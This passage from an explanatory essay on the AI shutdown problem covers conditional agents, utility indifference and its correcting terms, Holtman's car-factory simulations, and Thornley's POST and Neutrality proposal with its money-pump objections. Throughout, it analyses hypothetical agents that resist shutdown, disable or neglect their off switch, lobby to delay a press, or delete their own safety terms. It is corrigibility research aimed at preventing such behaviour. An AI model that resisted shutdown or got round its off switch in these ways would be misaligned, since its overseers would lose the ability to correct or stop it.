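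In practice the gap may rarely arise. Thornley argues that a competent agent will never treat any length of life as impossible. If it did, and it updated its beliefs on evidence in the standard way, nothing it observed could change its mind. It would also be willing to bet everything it had, for no gain, on not living that long. So suppose that the agent loses its first clip by trying to quit, and that the attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, after which the agent makes two clips at the second step. Quitting then has a conditional expected utility of 2, all of which comes from the case where the attempt fails. That is the same as resisting and less than allowing.

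The agent's indifference to its chance of survival keeps it from resisting shutdown, but can also give it an incentive to arrange to be switched off in only those cases that would have gone badly. This indifference doesn't require false beliefs. The agent knows that it will probably be off by the second step but gives that fact no weight in its choice.

Martin and colleagues describe an agent, AIXI, that comes to reason somewhat like the conditional agent by mistake. Unlike the version that knows its environment, AIXI has to learn from experience how dangerous the world is. Because it only ever experiences survival, each risk it survives makes it more confident that it was never in danger. Over time, its estimate of the chance of death on the path it is following falls to zero, however dangerous that path is. It comes to use probabilities rescaled to ignore death at each step, much as the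 conditional agent does. The two still differ, because AIXI can go on believing that jumping off a cliff would kill it if it has never jumped, so it may still try to avoid dangers it hasn't yet faced.

A well-known worry about the conditional agent's reasoning is that it ignores how the agent's choice affects whether it stays on. The agent prefers Allow because Allow is better if it stays on. The philosopher James Joyce describes a case in which similar reasoning is plainly foolish. A shady character asks you for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether you come back to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, you will wish you had kept the money. But you should pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely.

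Thornley discusses this objection in defending a different proposal, but the reply also works here. The case depends on your preferring an intact windscreen without the $10 to a smashed one with it. An agent with the corresponding preference would rather survive and make two clips than make one clip and stop, so that agent would be foolish to ignore its chances of surviving. An agent with a conditional goal has no such preference. Whether its reasoning is defensible therefore depends on whether it is indifferent to being off, which the calculation can't establish.

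Conditional expected utility requires changing how an agent evaluates its options, but a designer may be able to change only the utility the agent gets from each outcome. Giving the agent a fixed utility for being off won't produce the same choices, because the right amount varies with the job. The choices will be the same if the utility for being off always equals what the agent would have expected to get by staying on, and a method called utility indifference uses this kind of adjustment.

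## Utility indifference: compensating the agent for being shut down

Utility indifference compensates an agent for being shut down by giving it the utility it would have expected from continuing to run. The agent still maximises expected utility, but it has no reason to cause or prevent its own shutdown. A bookmaker could do the same for cancelled races by paying bettors the expected value of their bets instead of a refund. Bettors would then have no reason to save or sabotage a race, but they would still have a reason to back the best horse.

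### A detonator that isn't worth seizing

The proposal goes back to Stuart Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person ready to set off explosives and destroy it at the first sign of defection. An AI that meant to defect would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If it didn't mind whether the explosives went off, it would have no reason to do this. Simpler plans are less likely to fail, so if it did defect, it would probably leave the detonator alone.

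The designer could try to achieve this by making destruction worth as much to the AI as successful defection. But designers who knew what defection was worth to the AI would simply make it worthless. Armstrong's method takes the figure from the AI's own utility function. The signal from the detonator passes through a random event, such as a quantum measurement, which nearly always lets it through but occasionally blocks it. The designer groups together the possible worlds that have the same history up to that event. In each group, the worlds where the signal gets through receive a new utility:

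v(w) = u(w) − U(through) + U(blocked)

u(w) is the original utility of the world w, and U(through) and U(blocked) are the expected utilities of the worlds in w's group where the signal gets through and where it is blocked. All other worlds keep their original utility. The two kinds of world now have the same expected utility, so the AI gains nothing by changing the chance that the signal gets through. The designer can make this change without understanding u.

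Utility indifference changes only the AI's values, so the AI can know that the button exists and works. An alternative that might seem easier is to make the AI believe that nobody will ever press the button. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, objects that this belief is hard to define in basic terms, and that planting a false belief in a very capable system could have dangerous and unpredictable effects.

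### Five requirements and a correcting term

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned the idea into a small formal problem. The agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The task is to find a utility function U that meets five requirements:

1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if somebody presses the button.
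2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or cause anyone else to.
4. It gives the agent an incentive to build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues want an agent that has no incentive to resist shutdown. With a penalty for tampering, like the one that could have deterred the coffee robot, the agent would still have a reason to get round the button, and also to search for methods that the definition of tampering doesn't cover. They compare such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil.

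Soares and colleagues give their agent two utility functions. U_N describes its normal goal, such as making paperclips, and U_S describes shutting down properly. The simplest way to combine them is to apply U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. This fails in the same way as a fixed score for being off. In the paperclip example, their formula for the value of shutdown below which the agent gains by preventing shutdown gives the same threshold as before, 1.875.

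They therefore add a correcting term, f, to the second utility function:

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody presses it

Here a₁ is the agent's first action, o is what it then observes, including whether anyone has pressed the button, and a₂ is its second action. The correcting term is

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

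where E[U_N | no press; a₁] is the expected value of U_N if the agent does a₁ and nobody presses the button, and E[U_S | press; a₁] is the expected value of U_S if the agent does a₁ and somebody does. The first part of f is a bonus that compensates the agent for what it would have achieved by carrying on. The second part is a penalty that takes away whatever it expects to gain from shutting down.

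Once somebody has pressed the button, the agent's second action can't change f, so the agent does whatever U_S ranks highest, which is to shut down.

### Why the agent disregards the chance of a press

Before the press, the agent's expected utility for an action a₁ is

P(no press) × E[U_N | no press; a₁] + P(press) × (E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁))

where both probabilities suppose that the agent does a₁. Substituting the definition of f makes the two U_S terms cancel, so the bracket becomes E[U_N | no press; a₁]. Both cases are now worth the same amount, and since the two probabilities add up to one, they drop out:

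E[U; a₁] = E[U_N | no press; a₁]

This is the expected utility of the agent's normal goal, conditional on the agent staying on. Before the button is pressed, a utility-indifferent agent therefore chooses exactly as if it counted only the futures in which it keeps running. Soares and colleagues describe it as acting like an agent with the normal goal that believes nobody will press the button.

For the paperclip agent, suppose a proper shutdown has a U_S value of 1. The correcting term is then 3 − 1 = 2 if the agent allows shutdown and 2 − 1 = 1 if it resists.

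| Option | Value if nobody presses | Value if somebody presses | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | (0.1 × 3) + (0.9 × 3) = 3 |
| Resist | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | (0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × 2) = 2 |

The agent allows the shutdown. Any other value for a proper shutdown would give the same totals, because f would change to match.

The formula also inherits the problem of undefined values, which arises here if the agent is certain that somebody will press the button. Armstrong wanted a truly random event partly to avoid this, since the agent can never become sure of its outcome.

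### Paying for a lost goal or letting it lapse

A compensated agent and an agent with a cancelled desire make the same choices before a press, but they value shutdown differently. A cancelled desire leaves being off unranked, whereas the compensated agent ranks every shutdown against every way of carrying on. It values a shutdown after Allow exactly as much as three clips, and more than carrying on and making two. It resembles a novelist who is content to die halfway through a book because she will get full credit for the finished one. She still cares about the book, whereas Williams's conditional desires would require her to stop caring.

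Since the compensated agent ranks all outcomes, it needs no special rule for choice under risk. But someone has to build in the compensation and then keep it accurate, whereas a goal that lapsed at shutdown would need no such updating. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent might start out indifferent and then win the lottery, giving it much more to lose from shutdown. In a realistic setting, the compensation needs a new value for every possible history of the agent's actions and observations.

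Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a case closer to a cancelled desire. Suppose an agent gets the same reward whenever a coin lands heads, whatever it has bet. It will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet wouldn't change its reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent whose reward is constant if some event happens behaves as if the event were impossible, provided it can't affect the event's probability.

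The proviso explains why a fixed score for being off didn't work in the paperclip example, where Allow and Resist lead to different chances of shutdown. If the chance were 0.9 either way, Allow would score 0.3 + 0.9*c* and Resist 0.2 + 0.9*c*, so the agent would choose Allow whatever *c* was. The designer needs a correcting term only because the agent can influence whether anyone shuts it down.

Unlike an agent whose only desire has lapsed, the compensated agent still has a goal after the shutdown button is pressed, because it switches to U_S. This is useful if it is halfway through a job that would be dangerous to abandon. But the designer then has to specify what counts as a proper shutdown. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent constructing a building should stop its heavy machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby, or take down what it has built, which might keep parts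 of the agent running for days.

Armstrong extends utility indifference from shutdown to retraining, which an agent has a reason to resist if its goal depends only on its still running. When the agent receives a signal to change goals, its utility falls by what it expects to achieve under the new goal and rises by what it would have expected under the old one. He proves that the agent will fully pursue the old goal before the signal and the new one afterwards, and will gain nothing by blocking or hastening the change. The compensation applies only to changes that arrive by the approved route, which Armstrong counts as an advantage because the agent should resist anyone else who tries to alter its goals.

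### Supposing that nobody presses the button

The expression "E[U_N | no press; a₁]" treats the absence of a press as information, which can change what the agent expects about everything else. Suppose a bold plan has an even chance of going well and making ten clips or going badly and making none, and supervisors will press the button if and only if it is going badly. A steady plan will make six clips, and the supervisors are unlikely to interrupt it. Given that nobody presses the button, the bold plan must be going well, so the agent values it at 10 and prefers it to the steady plan.

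The alternative is a causal supposition, in which the agent asks what would happen if someone held the button up, even if the supervisors would otherwise have pressed it, while everything that led to that moment stayed the same. The bold plan would still have an even chance of going badly, so it is worth 5 and the agent prefers the steady plan. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, the "do" in E[U_N | do(no press); a₁] marks this causal reading. The two readings agree in the original paperclip example because a press there carries no information about anything else.

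Soares and colleagues thought that this kind of reasoning might stop their agent from arranging to be shut down whenever its luck was bad, but they left it to others to investigate. The AI researchers Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor later proposed a rule based on causal suppositions, which is described in *Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. Their agent has no correcting term. It treats the probabilities that the shutdown button will or won't be pressed as fixed. It uses them to weight the value of its shutdown goal, supposing a press, and the value of its normal goal, supposing no press. It then looks for an action that is best given those probabilities and that also makes them accurate.

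Allow passes this test. If the agent treats the chance of a press as fixed at 0.9, allowing yields one more clip than resisting when the button isn't pressed and does no worse when it is. Allowing also makes the chance 0.9, as the agent assumed. The entry reports a suspicion that such an agent would misbehave because it ignores real connections between the press and other events. For example, if the supervisors pressed the button because they had seen a fire, an agent planning for a press in this way wouldn't expect a fire.

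Armstrong's random event makes it unnecessary to choose between the two readings. Whether a quantum measurement blocks the signal is independent of how well a plan is going, so conditioning on the result is equivalent to supposing it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke show how a supposition can also stop an agent from manipulating events other than shutdown. Their example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. If it gets a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, it gives wristbands to everyone. They change the reward to depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identification. The robot can't affect that, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. They warn that this method doesn't work when people need actual control over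 the agent, because the reward depends on what would have happened under a default policy and not on what people did.

### No reason to keep the off switch working

Soares and colleagues conclude that their utility function meets the first requirement and, with some reservations, the fifth. It also removes the simplest incentives to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button. But it fails the fourth requirement entirely, because the agent won't accept even the smallest loss to make sure it can still shut down.

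Suppose that maintaining its shutdown routine reduces the paperclip agent's expected output by a tenth of a clip, and that carrying on after a press has a U_S value of −100. If the agent maintains the routine, it expects 3 clips when nobody presses the button, and a press is worth 1 + (3 − 1) = 3. If it neglects the routine, it expects 3.1 clips, and a press is worth −100 + (3.1 + 100) = 3.1. Neglect is better whether or not the button is pressed, because the correcting term rises by as much as a failed shutdown lowers U_S.

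Arbital attributes the problem to the minus sign in front of the shutdown goal, while Soares and colleagues see a deeper conflict between their own requirements. An agent that behaves exactly like a paperclip maximiser until somebody presses the button can't also give up paperclips to keep the button working. They ask how much time and effort an agent should spend on keeping it working, since an agent that would do anything to preserve its shutdown routine might waste enormous resources checking it again and again.

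Armstrong and O'Rourke notice a related weakness, that an agent would lose nothing by deleting its own correcting term. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full value of the second goal. If the correcting term took away only 99 per cent of that value, a press would be worth 2.1 to the agent that neglected its shutdown routine and 3.01 to the one that maintained it. With a 0.9 chance of a press, maintenance would now be better. But the agent that maintained its routine would also get a little more from a press than from no press, which would give it a slight reason to want one.

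### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) attributes part of this failure to how Soares and colleagues modelled the agent. Their agent's utility function is outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman models the function as part of the world, where the agent or anyone else might change it.

Holtman's example is a simulated factory that earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six time steps, the public decides to stop petrol production and presses a button, and each petrol car then loses the factory 2 points. The agent can give up a tenth of a step's output to lobby for a later press. Without a correcting term, it lobbies whenever it has any power to delay the press. With Holtman's term, it builds petrol cars at full capacity for six steps and then switches to electric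 ones, however much lobbying power it has.

Holtman's correcting term is based on the state of the world when the shutdown button is pressed. It adds what an agent with the normal goal could still achieve from that point and subtracts what an agent with the shutdown goal could. An agent whose gamble has just failed is compensated only for what it could still have achieved after the failure, so the term works much like a causal supposition. In a simulated gamble where losing triggers a press, an agent based on the 2015 formula gambled even with a 30 per cent chance of winning, whereas Holtman's agent never gambled when the chance was below 50 per cent.

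Holtman also simulated how the 2015 formula behaves when the agent is certain that the button will be pressed, which leaves one value in the formula undefined. He set that value to zero, and the agent lobbied much as it had with no correcting term. He notes that no other constant would have worked.

Holtman proves that his agent has a reason to protect its shutdown goal, as long as there is some chance that the shutdown button will be pressed. After a press, the correcting term subtracts the score an unaltered agent would get on that goal. Suppose that score is 10. If the agent had let someone tamper with the goal and scored only 4, the term would still subtract 10. The agent would be 6 points worse off, so it prevents the tampering.

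The same reasoning doesn't protect the equipment that the agent needs after a press. If a machine breaks, even an unaltered agent would score less, so both amounts fall together. When Holtman's agent could give up one car to stop a process that would later disable electric production, it refused, and after the breakdown it produced nothing. He therefore adds a sixth requirement, that the agent must maintain whatever it will need to shut down successfully. He enforces this with a 10,000-point penalty whenever an agent with the shutdown goal would be unable to reach a minimum score. With the penalty, the agent gave up the car.

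Reducing the whole correcting term by a tenth also made the agent care about what happened after the press. This stopped the agent from building a second production line that nobody could switch off, but the agent began to lobby a little. Armstrong and O'Rourke's suggestion involves a similar compromise.

Holtman argues that the full design meets all six requirements, but only in a world that isn't hostile to the agent's safety features. In one simulation, a visitor offered the agent free petrol cars if it would delete its correcting term. It refused four cars and accepted six. An extra penalty of 10,000 points for any change to its goals raised the number of cars needed to about 5,000. Holtman warns that too large a penalty could lead an agent to build elaborate defences against unlikely accidents, such as meteorite strikes, or to give in to threats that aren't very credible.

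The correcting term also can't remove a reason to tamper with the button that comes from the normal goal. In another simulation, the agent was willing to disable the button when doing so raised car production by only 1 per cent for one step. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) had found a similar problem in a simpler scheme, which compensates the agent only for what it could expect once it has reached the button. Such an agent may still do better by avoiding the button.

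Holtman proposes making the shutdown button harder to tamper with. For example, a remote centre could keep sending the agent encrypted permission to continue. If the messages stopped, the agent would act as if the button had been pressed. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or attack the centre.

### Work on indifference since 2025

*The Veto Variable* (2026) still cites Soares and colleagues for the view that building an agent with a stable indifference to correction is an unsolved problem. Holtman's proofs concern an agent that plans to maximise an explicit reward function. Today's AI systems are trained networks, and nobody can simply add a term to their goals. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) similarly object that many proposals for shutdownable agents, including those with correcting terms, are hard to implement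 with machine learning or to test on current systems.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) moves the compensation into training. The agent's reward is what it would have received if it had rejected an update to its goals, plus a small bonus for accepting. The agent therefore learns to accept updates when they come, but otherwise to act as though it could refuse them without penalty. The method can start from any goal and doesn't require the agent to have a model of the world. It is closer to utility indifference than to a cancelled desire, because the agent accepts the update for a reward.

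*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks the agent's goals instead of balancing them against each other. Several safety goals come first, including leaving the chance of a successful shutdown unchanged, and the agent uses its ordinary task only to choose between actions that serve those goals equally well. This agent would give up any number of clips to keep its shutdown routine working, unlike the agent that neglected the routine to gain a tenth of a clip. The proof that the ranking makes the agent accept correction exactly as intended covers a single step of decision-making.

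## POST: preferences only between lives of equal length

Utility indifference gives the agent compensating utility so that it values shutdown and continued operation equally. Thornley instead proposes training agents to have no preferences between runs of different lengths. Such an agent would still have preferences between runs of the same length, but it would never prefer a two-step run to a one-step run, or the reverse. He arrived at this proposal by identifying which assumptions about an agent lead it to interfere with its off switch, then looking for one that a useful agent need not satisfy.

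### Why a useful agent will usually care about the button

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the agent in his theorem three options. It can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause a press. The six assumptions about this agent are:

1. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options it has.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead and takes account of what it will do later.
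3. It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.
4. If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
5. If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it doesn't mind which of them is likelier.
6. It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X to a lower one, with Y as the alternative.

Suppose the chance that an agent's shutdown button is pressed is 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent a press and 0.9 if it tries to cause one. The three acts change nothing else, and the agent doesn't mind tampering, so it is choosing only between different chances of running and stopping. If it prefers running, it will reliably try to prevent the press, and if it prefers stopping, it will reliably try to cause one. It has no reason to interfere only if it has no preference between the two.

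Thorstad objects that nobody in this set-up asks the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. A request would be evidence that carrying on could end badly, and an agent that respected people's wishes would not want to defy it. This objection limits the theorem to agents that neither learn much from such requests nor care much about them. But those are the agents Thornley is worried about, because he doubts that training can reliably produce any other kind.

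Whether a useful agent could lack a preference about the button depends on whether its preferences are complete. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If it is exactly indifferent, the slightest improvement to one option makes it prefer that option.

Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It can have a short run or a long one, and can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either. Between runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with 4 facts and a long run with 3. Then it must prefer a short run with 5 facts to that long run, and that long run to a short run with 3 facts. Each long run can therefore tie with at most one short run, so the agent can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one.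 In the rest it prefers either the shorter or the longer run, which will often give it a reason to interfere with the button.

The effort of preventing a shutdown won't reliably deter the agent, because a useful agent has to be patient. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and doesn't mind whether it stops after the first step or runs for a second step and discovers nothing. It will then give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown at the second. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up.

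Designers could try to make an agent violate the third assumption by training it to dislike tampering. Thornley thinks this can be part of a solution, but that nobody could be confident the dislike would cover every way of tampering, such as building a decoy button, or would outweigh a much larger prize than any the agent met in training. The theorem doesn't apply to the compensated agents of the previous proposals, because they violate the first assumption, but those agents have no reason to keep the button working. Thornley decided to give up completeness instead.

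### Having no preference without being indifferent

Thornley defines a preference as a reliable choice of one option over another, so an agent lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. An agent can lack a preference in two ways, which differ in how improving one of the options affects its choices.

In a blog post, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, Thornley illustrates the difference between indifference and a preferential gap with envelopes and careers. Someone who is indifferent between two envelopes, each containing three dollar bills, will choose one if another dollar is added to it. But if someone can't decide between being an accountant and being a clown, raising the accountant's salary by a dollar probably won't settle it. They have a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that survives improving or worsening one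 of the options. An agent with any preferential gaps has incomplete preferences.

Thornley's condition has the name POST, for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory is one possible whole run of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. An agent satisfies POST if:

1. it has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and
2. it lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

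The paperclip agent would then prefer two clips to one in a one-step run, and three clips to two in a two-step run. Offered a one-step run with one clip or a two-step run with three, it would sometimes choose the shorter run and sometimes the longer. This would hold even if the longer run produced a million clips. The fact-discovering agent could likewise keep all its preferences between runs of the same length and have none in any of the 36 pairs where the lengths differ.

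### Why the agent doesn't toss a coin

Thornley argues that an agent can pick at random between long and short runs without also picking at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it, which would make the agent useless. His reason is that outside the training environment the agent never gets to choose a length. It chooses between acts whose results are uncertain, and resisting and allowing can each lead to a short run or a long one, with different probabilities. So he needs to show how POST affects choices between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various runs with various probabilities.

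If two lotteries have no possible length in common, Thornley assumes that an agent can prefer one to the other only if it prefers some possible run of one to some possible run of the other. Those runs always differ in length, so a POST agent has no preference between them, and therefore none between the lotteries.

If two lotteries have some possible lengths in common but not all, the argument is more intricate. Suppose there are three equally likely circumstances, and six options that lead to these runs:

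| Option | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | short, 3 clips | short, 3 clips | short, 3 clips |
| B | short, 2 clips | short, 2 clips | long, 5 clips |
| C | short, 1 clip | long, 4 clips | long, 4 clips |
| D | long, 3 clips | long, 3 clips | long, 3 clips |
| E | short, 5 clips | long, 2 clips | long, 2 clips |
| F | short, 4 clips | short, 4 clips | long, 1 clip |

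A looks better than B because it gives one more clip in two of the circumstances, and in the other the two runs have different lengths, so the agent has no preference between them. For the same reason, B looks better than C, C than D, D than E, E than F, and F than A. An agent that followed this reasoning throughout would have circular preferences, which Thornley assumes competent agents don't have. He also assumes that if an agent had a preference between any two lotteries that share only some of their lengths, it would have one in cases as clear as these. So a POST agent has no preferences between such lotteries. In the table, it can still prefer B to C and E to F, since the lotteries in each pair have exactly the same possible lengths, but it has no preference in the other four comparisons.

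The agent therefore has preferences only between lotteries that allow exactly the same lengths of life. This restriction has little effect, because a competent agent never treats any length as impossible. All its real options allow the same lengths, so it can have preferences between them.

### Not paying to change the odds

To get from here to an agent that allows shutdown, Thornley relies on a principle about costs. For example, an ice cream shop might give away a free cone and spin a wheel to decide the flavour. If you had no preference between any of the flavours, you would surely refuse to pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel towards a flavour of your choice, even if you had to pay only when one particular flavour came up.

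In general, suppose an agent lacks a preference between the possible results of a lottery. A second lottery has different odds, each of its results is no better than the corresponding result of the first, and at least one is worse. Under the principle, the agent prefers the first lottery.

Thornley argues that violating this principle would be odd. Suppose customers can either choose a flavour or spin the wheel on Mondays, but have to spin on Tuesdays. Someone who is happy to spin on Monday but pays a bribe on Tuesday seems both to care and not to care about the flavour.

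He also expects training to instil the principle. The user of a coffee-fetching robot doesn't care which of two identical cups it takes, so the robot can pick at random. If it bribes the barista to hand over the right-hand cup, it wastes the user's money, and training will discourage this. The argument is weaker for lengths of life, because people often do care how long a useful machine keeps working, so ordinary training may not discourage a robot from spending a little to stay on. The ice cream shop argument doesn't have this weakness, because it concerns only whether the agent's own choices are consistent with each other.

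POST and this principle together imply what Thornley calls Neutrality, the condition that the agent never gives anything up merely to shift probability between different lengths of life. More exactly, when two options allow the same lengths, the agent reliably chooses one of them if it likes that option at least as much as the other given each possible length and prefers it given at least one.

The proof splits each option into parts by length. In the paperclip example, under POST the agent has no preference between the one-step part and the two-step part of either option. Resisting shutdown changes the odds of the two lengths and leaves the agent with one paperclip fewer in each. This is like bribing the ice cream seller and getting a smaller cone whatever happens. So the agent reliably allows the shutdown.

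Quitting also leaves the agent with one fewer clip at either length if the attempt might fail, so a neutral agent doesn't quit. If the agent were certain that quitting would work, it would have no preference between quitting and allowing, and might do either, but Thornley's argument about competence rules out that certainty.

### What resisting shutdown has to cost

Neutrality applies only if resisting shutdown uses up resources the agent could have put toward its goal, so Thornley adds the premise that it nearly always does. Blocking a button or copying itself to another server takes time, energy or computing power. A neutral agent won't resist if some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good as resisting given each possible length of its life, and better given at least one, whatever other options it has.

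The coffee robot needed a penalty of more than 0.27 to deter it from disabling its switch, and that figure grew with the number of cups it expected to deliver. A penalty of 0.001 would deter a neutral agent, whether it expected to deliver one cup or a thousand, because there is no gain from surviving for the penalty to outweigh. Thornley doubts that anyone can train an agent to have a strong and general dislike of tampering, but he points out that even a weak and patchy one would help deter a neutral agent. People could also add to the penalty, for example by refusing to trade with agents that they catch resisting shutdown.

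The premise isn't true in every case. Thornley imagines an agent that builds its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Resisting takes this agent no extra resources, since it would have built there anyway. Thornley replies that the agent would leave the button alone if it were somewhere else, and would be very unlikely to block every shutdown method by accident if there were several separate ones. The premise can also fail if the agent treats surviving an attempt to resist as evidence of its own power.

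### Neutrality+ and long-term plans

Neutrality settles a choice only when one option is at least as good as the other at every possible length of life, and many ordinary choices aren't like that. Suppose an agent managing a user's money can choose Exploit, which earns $1 at the first step and nothing at the second, or Invest, which earns nothing at the first step and $3 at the second. Exploit is better if shutdown comes after one step, and Invest is better if it comes after two. To be useful, the agent needs some way to weigh one length against the other.

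Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. For two options X and Y that allow the same finite set of lengths, the agent reliably chooses X if

Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l)

where the sum runs over the possible lengths l, X_l is what the agent can expect from X given that its run has length l, and u_l is a utility function for runs of that length. An ordinary maximiser multiplies each term by the probability of that length before adding them up. A neutral+ agent leaves those probabilities out. Exploit scores 1 + 1 = 2 and Invest scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

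Adding u_1 to u_2 makes sense only if they are on the same scale. Since the agent has no preferences between lengths, we can't set the scale by comparing a short run with a long one. Thornley sets it with lotteries that give both lengths an equal chance, an idea he takes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. One lottery adds a dollar only if the run is short, and the other adds a dollar only if it is long. If the agent is indifferent between them, an extra dollar has the same utility at either length.

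Two more assumptions then produce the sum. One is that the agent's preferences are transitive, as in the theorem about the button. The other is that if the agent is indifferent between two lotteries with the same odds on each length, it stays indifferent when both are mixed with a third. In the investment case, write each option as a pair of utilities, for a short run and a long one, so that Invest is (0, 3) and Exploit is (1, 1). By Neutrality, the agent prefers (0, 3) to (0, 2.4). When the two lengths are equally likely, the common scale lets utility move from one to the other, so the agent is indifferent between (0, 2.4) and (1.2, 1.2). By Neutrality again, it prefers (1.2, 1.2) to (1, 1). By transitivity, it therefore prefers Invest to Exploit.

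In the paperclip example, the methods give these scores:

| Method | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected utility | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Conditional expected utility | 3 | 2 |
| Neutrality+ | 4 | 2 |

A neutral+ agent behaves like a maximiser who is certain that nothing it does can change how long it will run. Thornley suggests imagining how you would behave if you were certain that you couldn't affect your chance of dying at any moment. You would still save for the future if you didn't expect to die soon, but you wouldn't try to live longer. Like the conditional agent, a neutral+ agent needs no false beliefs to behave this way.

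The conditional agent and the compensated agent also allow shutdown here, but they act as though nobody will ever switch them off. Suppose Exploit earns $5 at the first step and nothing afterwards, while Invest earns nothing at the first step and $6 at the second. Both agents would invest even if they were almost certain to be shut down before the payoff. The neutral+ agent would score Exploit at 10 and Invest at 6, so it would choose Exploit. If its designers thought long runs were much more likely than short ones, they could give dollars less weight in short runs, and the agent would invest if that weight were below one fifth. The weight would then stay fixed, whatever the agent learned about its chances of shutdown.

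### Money pumps

Many writers on AI have doubted that a capable agent could keep incomplete preferences, because other agents might exploit it. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) examines arguments that an otherwise rational agent with certain kinds of preferences would end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even if it knew in advance what choices it would face. If incomplete preferences had this effect, a capable agent might fill in its preferential gaps to avoid such losses, and it would then no longer satisfy POST.

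Suppose a POST agent can take a short run with three clips or go on to another choice. If it goes on, it can have a long run with three clips or a short run with two. It has no preference between the short run with three clips and the long run, so it may go on. It also has no preference between the long run and the short run with two clips, so it may then choose the two clips. It ends up with two clips when it could have had three in a run of the same length. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that incomplete preferences lead agents into losing sequences like this, and Wentworth withdraws his earlier view that such preferences are harmless.

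Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that the agent can avoid the loss by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. In the example, it would go on and then take the long run. Philosophers call keeping to a plan like this resolute choice. Thornley argues that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows what choices are coming and its preferences are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z). Such an agent turns down an option only if some later option is no worse. The policy therefore can't rule out an option the agent likes more than all the others, because every remaining option would then be worse than the one it turned down. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives formal theorems for a similar conclusion.

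A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* suspects that Petersen's rule only moves the problem, because an agent that follows it has settled the gaps in its preferences at the start instead of gradually. The example gives this worry some support. Once the agent has turned down the short run with three clips, it reliably refuses the short run with two and takes the long one. POST was meant to prevent an agent from reliably choosing a longer run.

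A better defence is Thornley's point that competent agents always choose between options that allow the same lengths of life. A neutral+ agent has complete preferences between all such options. The gaps in its preferences arise only when each option guarantees a different length, and it faces such choices in training but not afterwards. To exploit those gaps, a trader would have to offer an option that the agent thought ruled out some length of life.

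A different money pump is harder to dismiss. Expected utility theory includes the axiom of Independence, which requires a preference between X and Y to survive mixing each of them with the same third option. Thornley concedes that neutral agents violate it. In his example, X leads to a one-step run with one clip (probability 0.8) or a two-step run with six (0.2). Y leads to a one-step run with one clip (0.2) or a two-step run with five (0.8). Y resembles resisting shutdown, and a neutral agent prefers X. Now suppose a coin is tossed first. If it lands heads, the agent chooses between X and Y, and if it lands tails, the agent has a two-step run with only one clip. Before the toss, planning to choose X gives an average of about 1.8 clips in two-step runs, and planning to choose Y gives about 2.8. The agent would therefore like to commit to Y before the toss, but if the coin lands heads it will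 want X.

Resolute choice would make matters worse, because an agent that kept to its plan would resist shutdown. The agent might also alter its own preferences before the toss so that it would go through with Y. Thornley replies that this would probably be difficult and take a lot of resources, and that a neutral agent would do it in the way that used the fewest resources, which people would be likely to notice. He adds that the alteration that would benefit the agent most would usually be to shut down at once after all but the very best news, which is fairly harmless. These predictions about what future systems will find easy are less secure than the proofs.

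### How close this comes to Williams

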